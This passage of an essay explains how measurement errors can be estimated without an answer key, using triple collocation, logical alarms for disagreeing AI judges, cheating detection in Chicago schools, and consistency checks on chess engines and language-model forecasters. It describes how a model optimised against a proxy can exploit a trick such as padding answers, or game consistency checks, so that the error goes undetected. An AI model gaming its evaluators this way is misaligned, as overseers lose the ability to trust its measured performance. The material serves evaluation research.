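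### Measures on different scales

Clocks all measure time in the same units, but we can't subtract an interviewer's rating out of 10 from an exam mark out of 100. Even two wind gauges that both report metres per second may respond differently to the same change in the wind. Stoffelen (1998), in *Towards the True Near-Surface Wind Speed*, introduced triple collocation, which estimates the relative scales of three measures along with their errors. It describes each reading as

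X₁ = k₁ + s₁T + e₁,

where k₁ is a constant offset and s₁ is how much the reading changes when the true value changes by one unit.

The method uses covariances between the readings instead of their differences. If the errors are independent of each other and of T, they contribute nothing to the covariance between two measures, which is

Q₁₂ = s₁s₂ × var(T).

Multiplying two of these covariances and dividing by the third isolates the part of the first measure's variance that comes from the true value:

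Q₁₂ × Q₁₃ / Q₂₃ = s₁² × var(T).

A measure's error variance is its total variance minus the variance due to true differences. Suppose that exam marks have a variance of 5. Their covariance is 8 with interview ratings and 2 with coursework marks, and the covariance between interview ratings and coursework marks is 4. True differences between pupils account for 8 × 2 / 4 = 4 of the variance in exam marks, so the error variance is 5 − 4 = 1. Dividing the covariance of interview ratings and coursework marks by that of exam marks and coursework marks gives 4 / 2 = 2, so interview ratings change twice as much as exam marks for the same true difference between pupils.

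*Extended triple collocation* (McColl, Vogelzang and colleagues, 2014) showed that the same covariances give each measure's correlation with the unknown true value, without further assumptions. The square of this correlation is the share of the measure's variance that comes from the true value. For the exam this share is 4/5, so the correlation is 0.89. The correlation is useful because the same error matters more when the target varies less. A one-point error matters little if pupils differ by 20 points, but it can easily change their order if they differ by half a point.

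McColl and colleagues applied this method to ocean winds, using buoys, satellite radars called scatterometers, and a weather forecast. From 32,317 matched sets of three values, they estimated that one scatterometer product had a typical error of 1.05 metres per second in the east–west wind and a correlation of 0.985 with the true wind. They then repeated the analysis with other scatterometer products. The estimates for the buoys and the forecast should have stayed the same, since neither had changed, but they shifted by more than chance would explain. McColl and colleagues suspect that small violations of the method's assumptions caused the shift. Anyone with a fourth measure can run the same check by swapping it for one of the three and seeing whether the estimates for the other two change.

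An earlier analysis by Stoffelen, in *The Complexity of Validation*, reversed the usual ranking of the instruments by finding that the buoys, which had served as the reference, were the least accurate. In one component of the wind, the typical error was 2.64 metres per second for buoys, 1.87 for a scatterometer and 0.95 for the forecast. Much of the buoys' error arose because a buoy records the wind at one place, whereas the forecast describes a wide area, and because the readings could be up to three hours and 100 kilometres apart. After subtracting these effects, Stoffelen put the buoys' error at 1.80.

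*Triple collocation* (Vogelzang and Stoffelen, 2012), a guide to the method, defines the "true value" in these calculations as only what the three measures have in common. A real gust that only the buoy can register therefore counts as error. Counting a shared error as part of the true value is a more serious mistake for anyone trying to detect divergence. If the exam, the interview and the coursework all reward fluent writing or speech, the calculation treats fluency as part of learning, and the estimated errors don't include it.

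### Tests of the independence assumption

*Evaluation of Assumptions in Soil Moisture Triple Collocation Analysis* (Yilmaz and Crow, 2014) tested the assumptions at four watersheds with extensive instruments in the ground. It examined soil-moisture estimates from satellite radar, from satellite measurements of natural microwave radiation, and from a computer model of the land surface. Errors shared between estimates and errors that depended on the true moisture together made up a significant fraction of the estimates' variance. The shared errors had the larger effect and generally caused triple collocation to understate the true error.

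We should expect such understatement when all three measures share a flaw. If the true error variances are 1, 2 and 3 and every pair of errors has a covariance of 0.5, the three-cornered hat returns 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. If three measures had equal error variances, and their errors were as correlated as those in Kohli's panel of AI judges, the method would estimate each error variance at only 61% of its true value.

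Measures can share errors even if they work in different ways. *The Impact on Triple/N-Way Collocation-Based Validation of Remote Sensing Products* (Balasubramaniam and Ruf, 2025) compared three satellite instruments that infer wind speed from different physical effects. The differences between each instrument's readings and those of a weather model called ERA-5 were correlated across instruments. Some correlation would appear even if every error were independent, because ERA-5's error enters each difference. If the errors of ERA-5 and two instruments were independent and equal in size, the correlation between the two instruments' differences would be 0.5.

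But there are good reasons to expect shared errors here. ERA-5 uses data from two of the instruments, and the developers of the third used ERA-5 to calibrate it. AI developers create the same problem when they train several reward models on one set of human judgements. In one of Balasubramaniam and Ruf's simulations, the calculation failed when the correlation between two systems' errors exceeded about 0.3.

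### Verdicts instead of amounts

The same approach works for judges who give verdicts. Suppose that three judges decide whether programs are correct, and that each is as accurate on good programs as on bad ones. If the first judge is right with probability p₁, let r₁ = 2p₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one who guesses. Suppose also that the judges are independent given the truth. They will often agree because they are both right, but among the good programs, and separately among the bad ones, a mistake by one judge doesn't make a mistake by another more likely. The first two judges then agree with probability

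(1 + r₁r₂) / 2.

If judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of programs, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, the products r₁r₂, r₁r₃ and r₂r₃ are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The formula from triple collocation then gives

r₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

So r₁ is either 0.8 or −0.8. The three judges are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time under the first solution, and 10%, 20% and 30% of the time under the second. They agree with each other equally often under both, so no amount of unlabelled data can detect this swap of labels. Checking the judges on a few cases with known answers would settle which solution is right.

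Most real judges are better at recognising correct programs than incorrect ones, or the reverse, so we need two accuracy rates for each judge. With three judges, these six rates and the share of programs that are correct make seven unknowns. Three judges can produce eight patterns of verdicts. The frequencies of these patterns must add up to 100%, so they provide seven independent numbers, which is just enough to calculate the unknowns. Two judges are too few because they provide only three independent numbers for five unknowns.

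Steinhardt and Liang prove a version of this result for any number of classes. Three sources of evidence that are independent given the correct class determine the error rates, up to a reshuffling of the class names. Their theorem also covers models that give probabilities instead of verdicts, and it applies regardless of the training method or how much the new inputs differ from the training data. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many inputs. The method also needs more inputs when one class is rare or a source barely distinguishes between two classes, and no number of inputs is enough if the sources contain no information about the class.

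Independence given the truth can fail because some cases are harder than others. Suppose that half the programs are easy and half are hard, and that each of the three judges is right on 95% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones. Each judge is then right 75% of the time overall. But their mistakes cluster on the hard programs, so they agree more often than independent judges would, and the formula estimates their accuracy at 82%.

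Steinhardt and Liang discuss a similar problem with handwriting, where people write the digit 4 in several ways. They solve it by assuming independence only within each finer category, such as one way of writing a 4. This works only if the sources respond differently to different categories, so it wouldn't help with a flaw that makes a bad program look exactly like a good one to all three judges.

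### How optimisation changes the estimates

Suppose that three measures begin with independent errors and error variances of 1, 2 and 3. A developer then trains a model to score highly on the first measure. The model learns a trick, such as padding its answers, and uses it more in some answers than in others. In every measure that the trick fools, it adds the same error, with a variance of 4. The three-cornered hat now gives these estimates:

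| Measures fooled by the trick | First measure | Second measure | Third measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| First only | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| First and second | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| All three | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If the trick works on only the first measure, the estimated error of the optimised measure correctly rises from 1 to 5, and the developer doesn't need to observe the target to learn this. If the trick also works on the second measure, the two flawed measures appear unchanged, while the sound one appears to have become much worse. If it works on all three, the estimates are the same as before training. The warning sign of a negative estimate never appears.

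The developer may still be able to interpret the third row correctly by considering when the change happened. Nobody was optimising the third measure, so there is no obvious reason for it to have become less accurate just as training against the first began. A flaw shared by the other two measures is a better explanation, and the developer could test it by reading answers that the third measure scores differently from the other two. The inference is weaker if training has also produced unfamiliar answers, because the third measure might really be worse at assessing those.

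Triple collocation is also difficult to use when optimisation succeeds. When nearly every answer gets the highest possible score, as in Yang and colleagues' medical run, the scores hardly vary, so their covariances with the other two measures are close to zero. The error estimates for those two measures then depend on dividing one tiny number by another. Including answers from earlier in training would restore some variation, but the optimised measure's errors on those answers may differ from its errors on the new ones.

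A bias that is the same for every answer also has no effect on the variances. If training raises every answer's score on the first measure by three points without improving the answers, all the variances stay the same. The developer can detect this change by comparing averages, because the first measure's average will have risen relative to the other two. But if training adds three points on all three measures, the differences between their averages don't change either. Balasubramaniam and Ruf gave their simulated reference system a bias of up to 10 metres per second, and the estimated error variances hardly changed. The estimated error can therefore be very small even when all the readings are far too high. Known-answer cases can expose such a bias, provided that it affects their scores too.

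## Contradictions among measures

To calculate errors from three measures, we must assume something about how the errors are related. A weaker check needs no such assumption, because some sets of readings cannot all be accurate, whatever the truth is. If a school reports that each of its 200 pupils takes exactly one language, and that 110 take French and 100 take German, we can tell without visiting the school that at least one of these statements is wrong. The three-clock calculation sometimes gives a negative variance, which is a similar warning.

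### Thermometers that disagree with their own kind

De Luc's attempt to find the most accurate thermometer fluid depended on an assumption about how water takes up heat. Regnault asked for less. If a type of thermometer is accurate, he reasoned, all thermometers of that type must at least give the same reading in the same circumstances. He therefore varied how he built each type and compared the results. NYU's notes on Chang's book reproduce the readings he published in 1847 for mercury in two kinds of glass:

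| Air thermometer | Mercury in crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 |
| 200 | 201.25 | 199.70 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 |
| 300 | 305.72 | 301.08 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 |

In the last row the two mercury thermometers are 6.5 degrees apart, so at least one of them was wrong. Regnault also filled air thermometers with air at different densities, and up to about 340 degrees their readings never differed by more than 0.3 degrees. He concluded that only the air thermometer could be trusted above 100 degrees. Yet he used mercury thermometers inside his air thermometers to correct for the air in some thin tubes. Chang defends this because the corrections were small and the test was only whether the final readings agreed.

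Comparing measures to find contradictions relies on what Chang calls the principle of single value: a real physical property has no more than one value in a given situation. Neither logic nor experience can prove this, but it is hard to imagine one point in a room having two temperatures at once. The principle is less certain to hold for a target such as a good education. Two measures of it may disagree because each fits a different acceptable interpretation of the term, in which case neither has to be wrong.

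Agreement among measures proves much less than disagreement does. If every air thermometer read 210 when the true temperature was 200, they would agree perfectly, as would ten thermometers stuck at 20. Granados Mateo (2026), in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, stresses that Regnault showed only that air was more consistent than its rivals, and that one could always think of something else to vary. The test might also have been inconclusive, if several types of thermometer had each agreed with their own kind but not with one another, or if every type had failed.

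### What a disagreement proves

The same reasoning applies to verdicts. Suppose that two judges each say whether 100 programs are correct, and that they disagree about 30. In each of those 30 cases exactly one judge is wrong, so at least 30 of the 200 verdicts are wrong. The judges' average accuracy is at most 170/200, or 85%, and at least one of them can be no more accurate than that. In general, if two judges disagree on a share d of the items, at least one has an accuracy of no more than

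1 − d/2.

This bound holds whether or not the judges make independent errors, and however hard the programs are. It also holds when there are more than two possible verdicts, although both judges may then be wrong about a program they disagree on. But if the judges agree about all 100 programs, the bound is 100% and rules nothing out, since they may be right or wrong about all of them.

Two measures can disagree more often without making more errors. Suppose a reward model and a human reviewer each judge whether 100 answers are correct, and they disagree about 10 before training and 30 afterwards. Each disagreement includes one wrong verdict. Before training, they may also have agreed wrongly about 10 answers, which adds 20 wrong verdicts and brings the total to 30. If they are right whenever they agree after training, the total is still 30. To infer that training made the verdicts worse,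 we need some reason to think that the two rarely made the same mistake before. Their verdicts from before training on cases with known answers could provide that reason.

### Alarms that need no answer key

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, extends this logic to judges who have to reach a minimum accuracy on every type of item. Suppose a judge sorts ten programs into good and faulty. We can describe the judge's performance with three numbers: how many programs are really good, how many of those the judge calls good, and how many of the faulty ones the judge calls faulty. For a test of Q items, the number of possible combinations is

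(Q + 1)(Q + 2)(Q + 3) / 6,

which is 286 for ten items.

Now suppose we learn that the judge called four programs good and six faulty. There can't be more than four correct "good" verdicts or more than six correct "faulty" ones, which reduces the possibilities to 210. The numbers must also satisfy a linear equation:

correct "good" verdicts = good programs − wrong "faulty" verdicts.

The equation holds because the judge called every good program either good, correctly, or faulty, wrongly. If seven programs are good and only one of the six "faulty" verdicts is right, the judge called five good programs faulty. Only two of the programs it called good can then be good, so it can't have made three correct "good" verdicts. The equation leaves 5 × 7 = 35 possibilities, because anywhere from 0 to 4 of the "good" verdicts and from 0 to 6 of the "faulty" ones can be correct.

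To build an alarm, the user chooses a minimum accuracy that every judge must reach on every type of item. A computer then checks, for every possible composition of the answer key, whether all the judges could have reached that minimum. If no composition would allow this, at least one judge has fallen short. There are no false alarms, provided that the items have correct answers.

An illustration in Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024), *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, has 100 items of two types, A and B. One judge labels 60 items A and the other labels only 20 A. If 60 items really are A, the second judge recognised at most a third of them. But we don't know how many items are A, so we have to consider every possibility. There is a shortcut. If both judges recognise at least a share x of the As, then x times the number of As can't exceed 20, the smaller of their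 two counts. By the same argument, x times the number of Bs can't exceed 40. Adding these gives

100x ≤ 20 + 40.

A requirement above 60% therefore sets off the alarm whatever the true labels are, but a requirement of 50% does not, because both judges could have recognised more than half of each type if 33 items are A.

Corrada-Emmanuel also tried the alarm on real data from MT-Bench, in which graders compare two chatbots' answers and choose the first, the second or a tie. For 25 pairs of answers, the two graders were GPT-4 and a vote among the dataset's authors. One grader chose the first answer 5 times, the second 10 times and a tie 10 times. The other's counts were 4, 18 and 3. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that the alarm would go off for any required accuracy above 46%.

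The counts don't support that figure. The smaller counts for the three labels are 4, 10 and 3, which add up to 17, so by the shortcut the limit could be as high as 17/25, or 68%. The following answer key comes very close to it:

| Correct label | Items in the key | Most the first grader could get right | Most the second grader could get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 6 | 5 (83%) | 4 (67%) |
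| Second answer | 15 | 10 (67%) | 15 (100%) |
| Tie | 4 | 4 (100%) | 3 (75%) |

Both graders could have been right on at least two-thirds of the items with each label, so only a stricter requirement would set off the alarm. A companion paper, *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025), makes the same mistake in concluding that at least one grader must be below 50% on some label. The item-by-item verdicts it prints are compatible with the answer key above.

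The correction makes the alarm look weaker. By a vote of human experts, one of the graders was right about only one tie in seven (14%), and an alarm set at 50% would not have gone off. Counting disagreements works little better. The two graders disagreed about 9 of the 25 pairs, so they must have made at least 9 errors between them, but by the experts' vote they made 21.

An alarm based only on totals can also miss an obvious conflict. If two graders compare the same 20 pairs of answers, and each prefers the first answer in ten pairs and calls the other ten tied, their totals are identical even if they disagree about every pair. In that case at least 20 of their 40 verdicts are wrong, which the totals alone can't reveal, so it is worth keeping each grader's verdict on each item.

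### Improbable answers in Chicago

Most suspicious records are possible, even if they are improbable. At Fort Benning, hunters handed in more pig tails than there were pigs on the base when the bounty began. This is possible because pigs breed, and we can call the number implausible only if we know how fast they breed. An improbable record is suspicious only relative to a model of normal behaviour, and that model may be wrong.

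In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt built such a model to estimate how often Chicago public school teachers cheated on their pupils' behalf. The schools used a multiple-choice test, the Iowa Test of Basic Skills. Under a policy launched in 1996, the city put a school on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached national norms in reading. It also began to hold back pupils in some grades who scored too low. Jacob and Levitt had every test answer that pupils in grades three to seven gave from 1993 to 2000.

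Jacob and Levitt looked for two signs of cheating. One was a large rise in a class's scores followed by an unusually small rise, or a fall, when the same pupils took the next year's test. Gains from real learning should last longer. The other was a strange pattern of answers. They used pupils' past scores and backgrounds to predict how likely each pupil was to give each answer, then searched each class for the block of identical answers least likely to have arisen by chance. They also checked whether a class's answers were unusually similar overall, whether the similarity was concentrated on a few questions, and whether pupils got hard questions right while missing easy ones.

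None of this is impossible in an honest class. Fifteen weak pupils may all answer the last five questions correctly. To estimate how many classes had cheated, Jacob and Levitt made three assumptions:

1. Cheating makes both signs more likely.
2. Classes that cheated would otherwise have looked like the rest.
3. Among honest classes, the relation between the two signs is the same at every level of suspicion.

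Suspicious answers and large score jumps were only slightly related among the three-quarters of classes with the least suspicious answers. Among the most suspicious classes, large jumps suddenly became much more common. Jacob and Levitt used the slight relation to estimate how many of these classes would have had large jumps without cheating, and counted the excess as cheating. Depending on the cut-offs, they estimated that 3.4–5.6% of classes cheated on at least one of the four tests each year.

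I find the third assumption the least secure, because it concerns how honest classes behave in the range where honest and cheating classes are mixed. But two simulations support the method. When Jacob and Levitt shuffled pupils into imaginary classes, the method detected no cheating. When they simulated a good teacher who raised half the class's scores by six questions, it wrongly flagged the class only 2% of the time.

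The method missed a lot of simulated cheating, especially when it was subtle:

| Answers corrected | Caught when the answers were consecutive | Caught when they were scattered |
|---|---|---|
| Three, for a quarter of the class | 4% | 2% |
| Six, for half the class | under 60% | 34% |

The strongest evidence came from a retest. In 2002 the school system let Jacob and Levitt choose classes to sit another version of the test a few weeks after the first, with specially trained staff in charge. Next year's scores didn't exist yet, so they relied on the current year's gains and answer patterns. Jacob and Levitt (2002), in *Catching Cheating Teachers*, report the results for 117 classes, 76 of them under suspicion. A typical pupil gains about 15 points a year. These are the average changes in reading, except that the last row combines reading and mathematics:

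| Classes | Gain from 2001 to the first 2002 test | Change on the retest | Gain that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | 28.8 | −16.2 | 12.6 |
| Suspicious answers only | 16.6 | −8.8 | 7.8 |
| Large gains only | 20.6 | +0.5 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random | 14.5 | −2.3 | 12.2 |

The third row makes other explanations unlikely. If pupils had put less effort into the retest, or if large gains had been mostly luck, the classes with large gains and ordinary answers should also have fallen sharply. The contrast was smaller in mathematics, where the most suspicious classes lost 10.7 points and those with large gains but ordinary answers lost 3.3. The retest was a held-out indicator, and the odd answer patterns helped identify which classes to retest, but they missed some cases. The school system also retested four classes after anonymous tips, and these lost 6.8 points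 in reading, though none had been suspicious enough for Jacob and Levitt's list.

Suspected cheating also rose when pressure increased. In classes scoring one standard deviation below the mean, the probation policy raised the rate by about 0.43 percentage points and the policy of holding pupils back raised it by about 0.65, from a baseline of 1.1%. The rate did not change significantly in classes equally far above the mean, which had little to fear from either policy. A fault in the model of honest classes would not obviously produce this pattern.

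### Consistency checks on game players and forecasters

Contradictions are especially useful when an AI system is better at a task than anyone who could grade it. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses sets of questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, even though nobody knows the answers. If the system's answers aren't related in that way, at least one is wrong.

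Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human, scores each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If a position has no pawns and neither player can castle, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference to the game, so the score should stay the same. In a test on 200,000 random positions of this kind, the score changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases, by more than 0.25 in 0.6% and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. A beginner can recognise these errors without knowing which score is more accurate.

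Tests on random positions underestimated how inconsistent Leela could be. Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many serious failures when they used an algorithm that gradually altered positions to make Leela less consistent. Letting Leela search eight times as many moves before each evaluation reduced failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

GPT-4, then a leading language model, gave inconsistent forecasts of future events. The probabilities that an event will and won't happen should add up to 1, but GPT-4's total was off by more than 0.2 for 10.9% of the questions. On a harder check based on Bayes' theorem, which relates the probability of A given B to that of B given A, it was seriously inconsistent 58.8% of the time.

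Mistakes on different checks are hard to compare, so Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, put them on a common scale. They imagined a bettor who trades against the forecaster. If a forecaster gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, the bettor can sell a $1 bet on each for 60 cents, collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The size of the inconsistency is the profit that the bettor can guarantee. If the forecaster gives an event probability p and its opposite probability q, that profit under Paleka and colleagues' betting rules is

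−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

If a forecaster gives probability p that an event will happen and q that it won't, the inconsistency score is zero when p and q add up to 1. The score is about 0.010 for forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, and about 0.057 for 0.89 and 0.01, even though both totals are off by 0.1. The penalty is larger near certainty because a small difference in probability there can mean a large difference in the odds. A little noise, such as answering 48% one time and 50% the next, adds little to the score.

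Paleka and colleagues applied ten consistency checks to forecasts by models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on questions whose outcomes they already knew. They compared each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score, the average squared error of its probabilities. For a check on conditional probabilities, the two correlated at 0.92 on questions from prediction markets and similar sites, and at 0.71 on questions made from news articles. The negation check was much less reliable, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. Paleka and colleagues concede that part of the relation exists because better models do better at everything, and they tested only a small range of forecasters.

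Newer models usually pass the simplest checks. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested whether forecasts respected two kinds of logical relation between the possible outcomes of an event, and most models did very well. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) applied a more demanding test: whether someone could guarantee a profit by betting against a whole set of stock-market forecasts. Such profits were common and often sizeable, and their size depended strongly on how the researchers asked for the forecasts. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, although coherence varied more between models than accuracy did.

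### Finding the faulty reading

Suppose a forecaster gives a team a 50% chance of winning a tournament and a 40% chance of surviving the first round, which it must do to win. The first number may be too high, the second may be too low, or both may be wrong. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued more generally that an experiment can never refute a single hypothesis, only a whole group of them, so we can always keep the hypothesis we like by giving up another.

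The assumed relation between the questions can also be wrong. Fluri and colleagues used a language model to reword questions and checked the results by hand, because a slight change in meaning can make two correct answers seem contradictory. Likewise, the school's language figures would be compatible if ten pupils took both French and German.

Leaving out each measure in turn can help narrow down which one is wrong. If an exam, an interview and a coursework mark can't all be accurate, but the conflict disappears when we drop the exam, then the exam is the obvious one to suspect, though the interview and the coursework may agree only because they share a flaw. Timing can strengthen the suspicion, for instance if the conflict began when teachers' pay came to depend on the exam. Checking the measures against a few cases where the true answer is known can often show which measure is wrong.

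An answer key can be wrong, just as judges can, so Corrada-Emmanuel suggests treating it as one more judge. If two graders' answers allow both to meet the required accuracy, but all three can't meet it once the key is included, the fault may lie with the graders or with the key. The human experts behind MT-Bench agreed with one another only about 80% of the time, so a conflict with their majority is weak evidence that a grader is at fault.

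### Consistent and wrong

Forecasts can be perfectly consistent with each other and still all be wrong. Suppose 1,024 forecasters answer the same ten unrelated yes-or-no questions about the future, each treating a different one of the 1,024 possible sets of answers as certain. Every forecaster would satisfy the laws of probability, and no bettor could be sure of a profit against any of them, even though one would be right about all ten questions and another would be wrong about all ten.

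One might still hope that the more coherent of two sets of reports is at least more likely to be true. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, and separately Erik Olsson, proved that no measure of coherence can guarantee this, even if the witnesses are independent and equally reliable. An example with three witnesses shows why. Each witness makes one report, and we compare two sets of reports. Before hearing the witnesses, we think the chances of different numbers of reports being false are as follows:

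| | None false | One false | Two false | Three false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 10% | 20% | 0% | 70% |
| Second set | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0% |

Suppose each witness is twice as likely to make a report if it is true as if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that all three reports are true rises to 35% for the first set and 29% for the second. If each witness is instead ten times as likely, the chances are 83% and 85%, so the second set is now more likely to be true. Each set's coherence depends on how well its reports fit together, which doesn't change with the witnesses' reliability, so any ranking of the sets by coherence must be wrong in one of the two cases.

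Giving more weight to measures that agree can make a shared error worse. Isaac describes how laboratories calculate Coordinated Universal Time, the basis of civil time, as a weighted average of many atomic clocks. A clock gets more weight if it has stayed close to past averages. If most of the clocks drifted together, the few that kept good time would look unstable and lose weight in the average. The laboratories guard against this by calibrating the clocks against others that count the oscillations of caesium atoms, which define the second. A panel of AI judges weighted by agreement could fail in the same way, usually with no independent standard to correct it.

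Consistency is weaker evidence against divergence when an optimiser is rewarded for it. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a forecaster has diverged, and that a sound forecaster passes our consistency checks 95% of the time and a diverged one 30% of the time. A pass then reduces the chance of divergence to 24%. If developers train the forecaster on these checks until it passes 95% of the time whether or not it is sound, a pass leaves the chance at 50%.

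A forecaster can pass seven of Paleka and colleagues' ten consistency checks, including the negation check, by answering 50% to every question. One of the three it fails concerns conditional probabilities. The chance of two events both happening should equal the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first, but 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. Paleka and colleagues also tried to make GPT-4o mini's forecasts more consistent by asking it several related questions and adjusting its probabilities towards a consistent set. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but they didn't reliably become more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

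Improving one kind of consistency can worsen another. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together, serious failures on the negation check fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but failures on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

Training for accuracy seems to improve consistency more reliably than training for consistency improves accuracy. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites research in which training on how events turned out made forecasts more consistent on Paleka and colleagues' checks, although consistency was not a training goal. But training for accuracy requires known outcomes, which people who depend on a proxy usually lack.

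A contradiction can lead to better forecasts if it prompts a search for the mistake. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) had a model answer related questions, such as whether a candidate would win by at least 1% and by at least 5%, then used the reasoning behind the conflicting answers to reconcile them. Both consistency and accuracy improved. Examining the reasoning is more promising than adjusting the numbers alone, because it may show that one forecast rests on a mistaken fact.

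Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained for consistency could learn to pass the checks without forecasting any better. They suggest having an adversary search for questions on which the model will contradict itself, and *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) builds its training around such an adversary. Training against an adversary makes a strategy like answering 50% to every question much harder to sustain. But an adversary that looks only for contradictions cannot detect a forecaster's errors if all its answers are consistent with the same false beliefs about the world.
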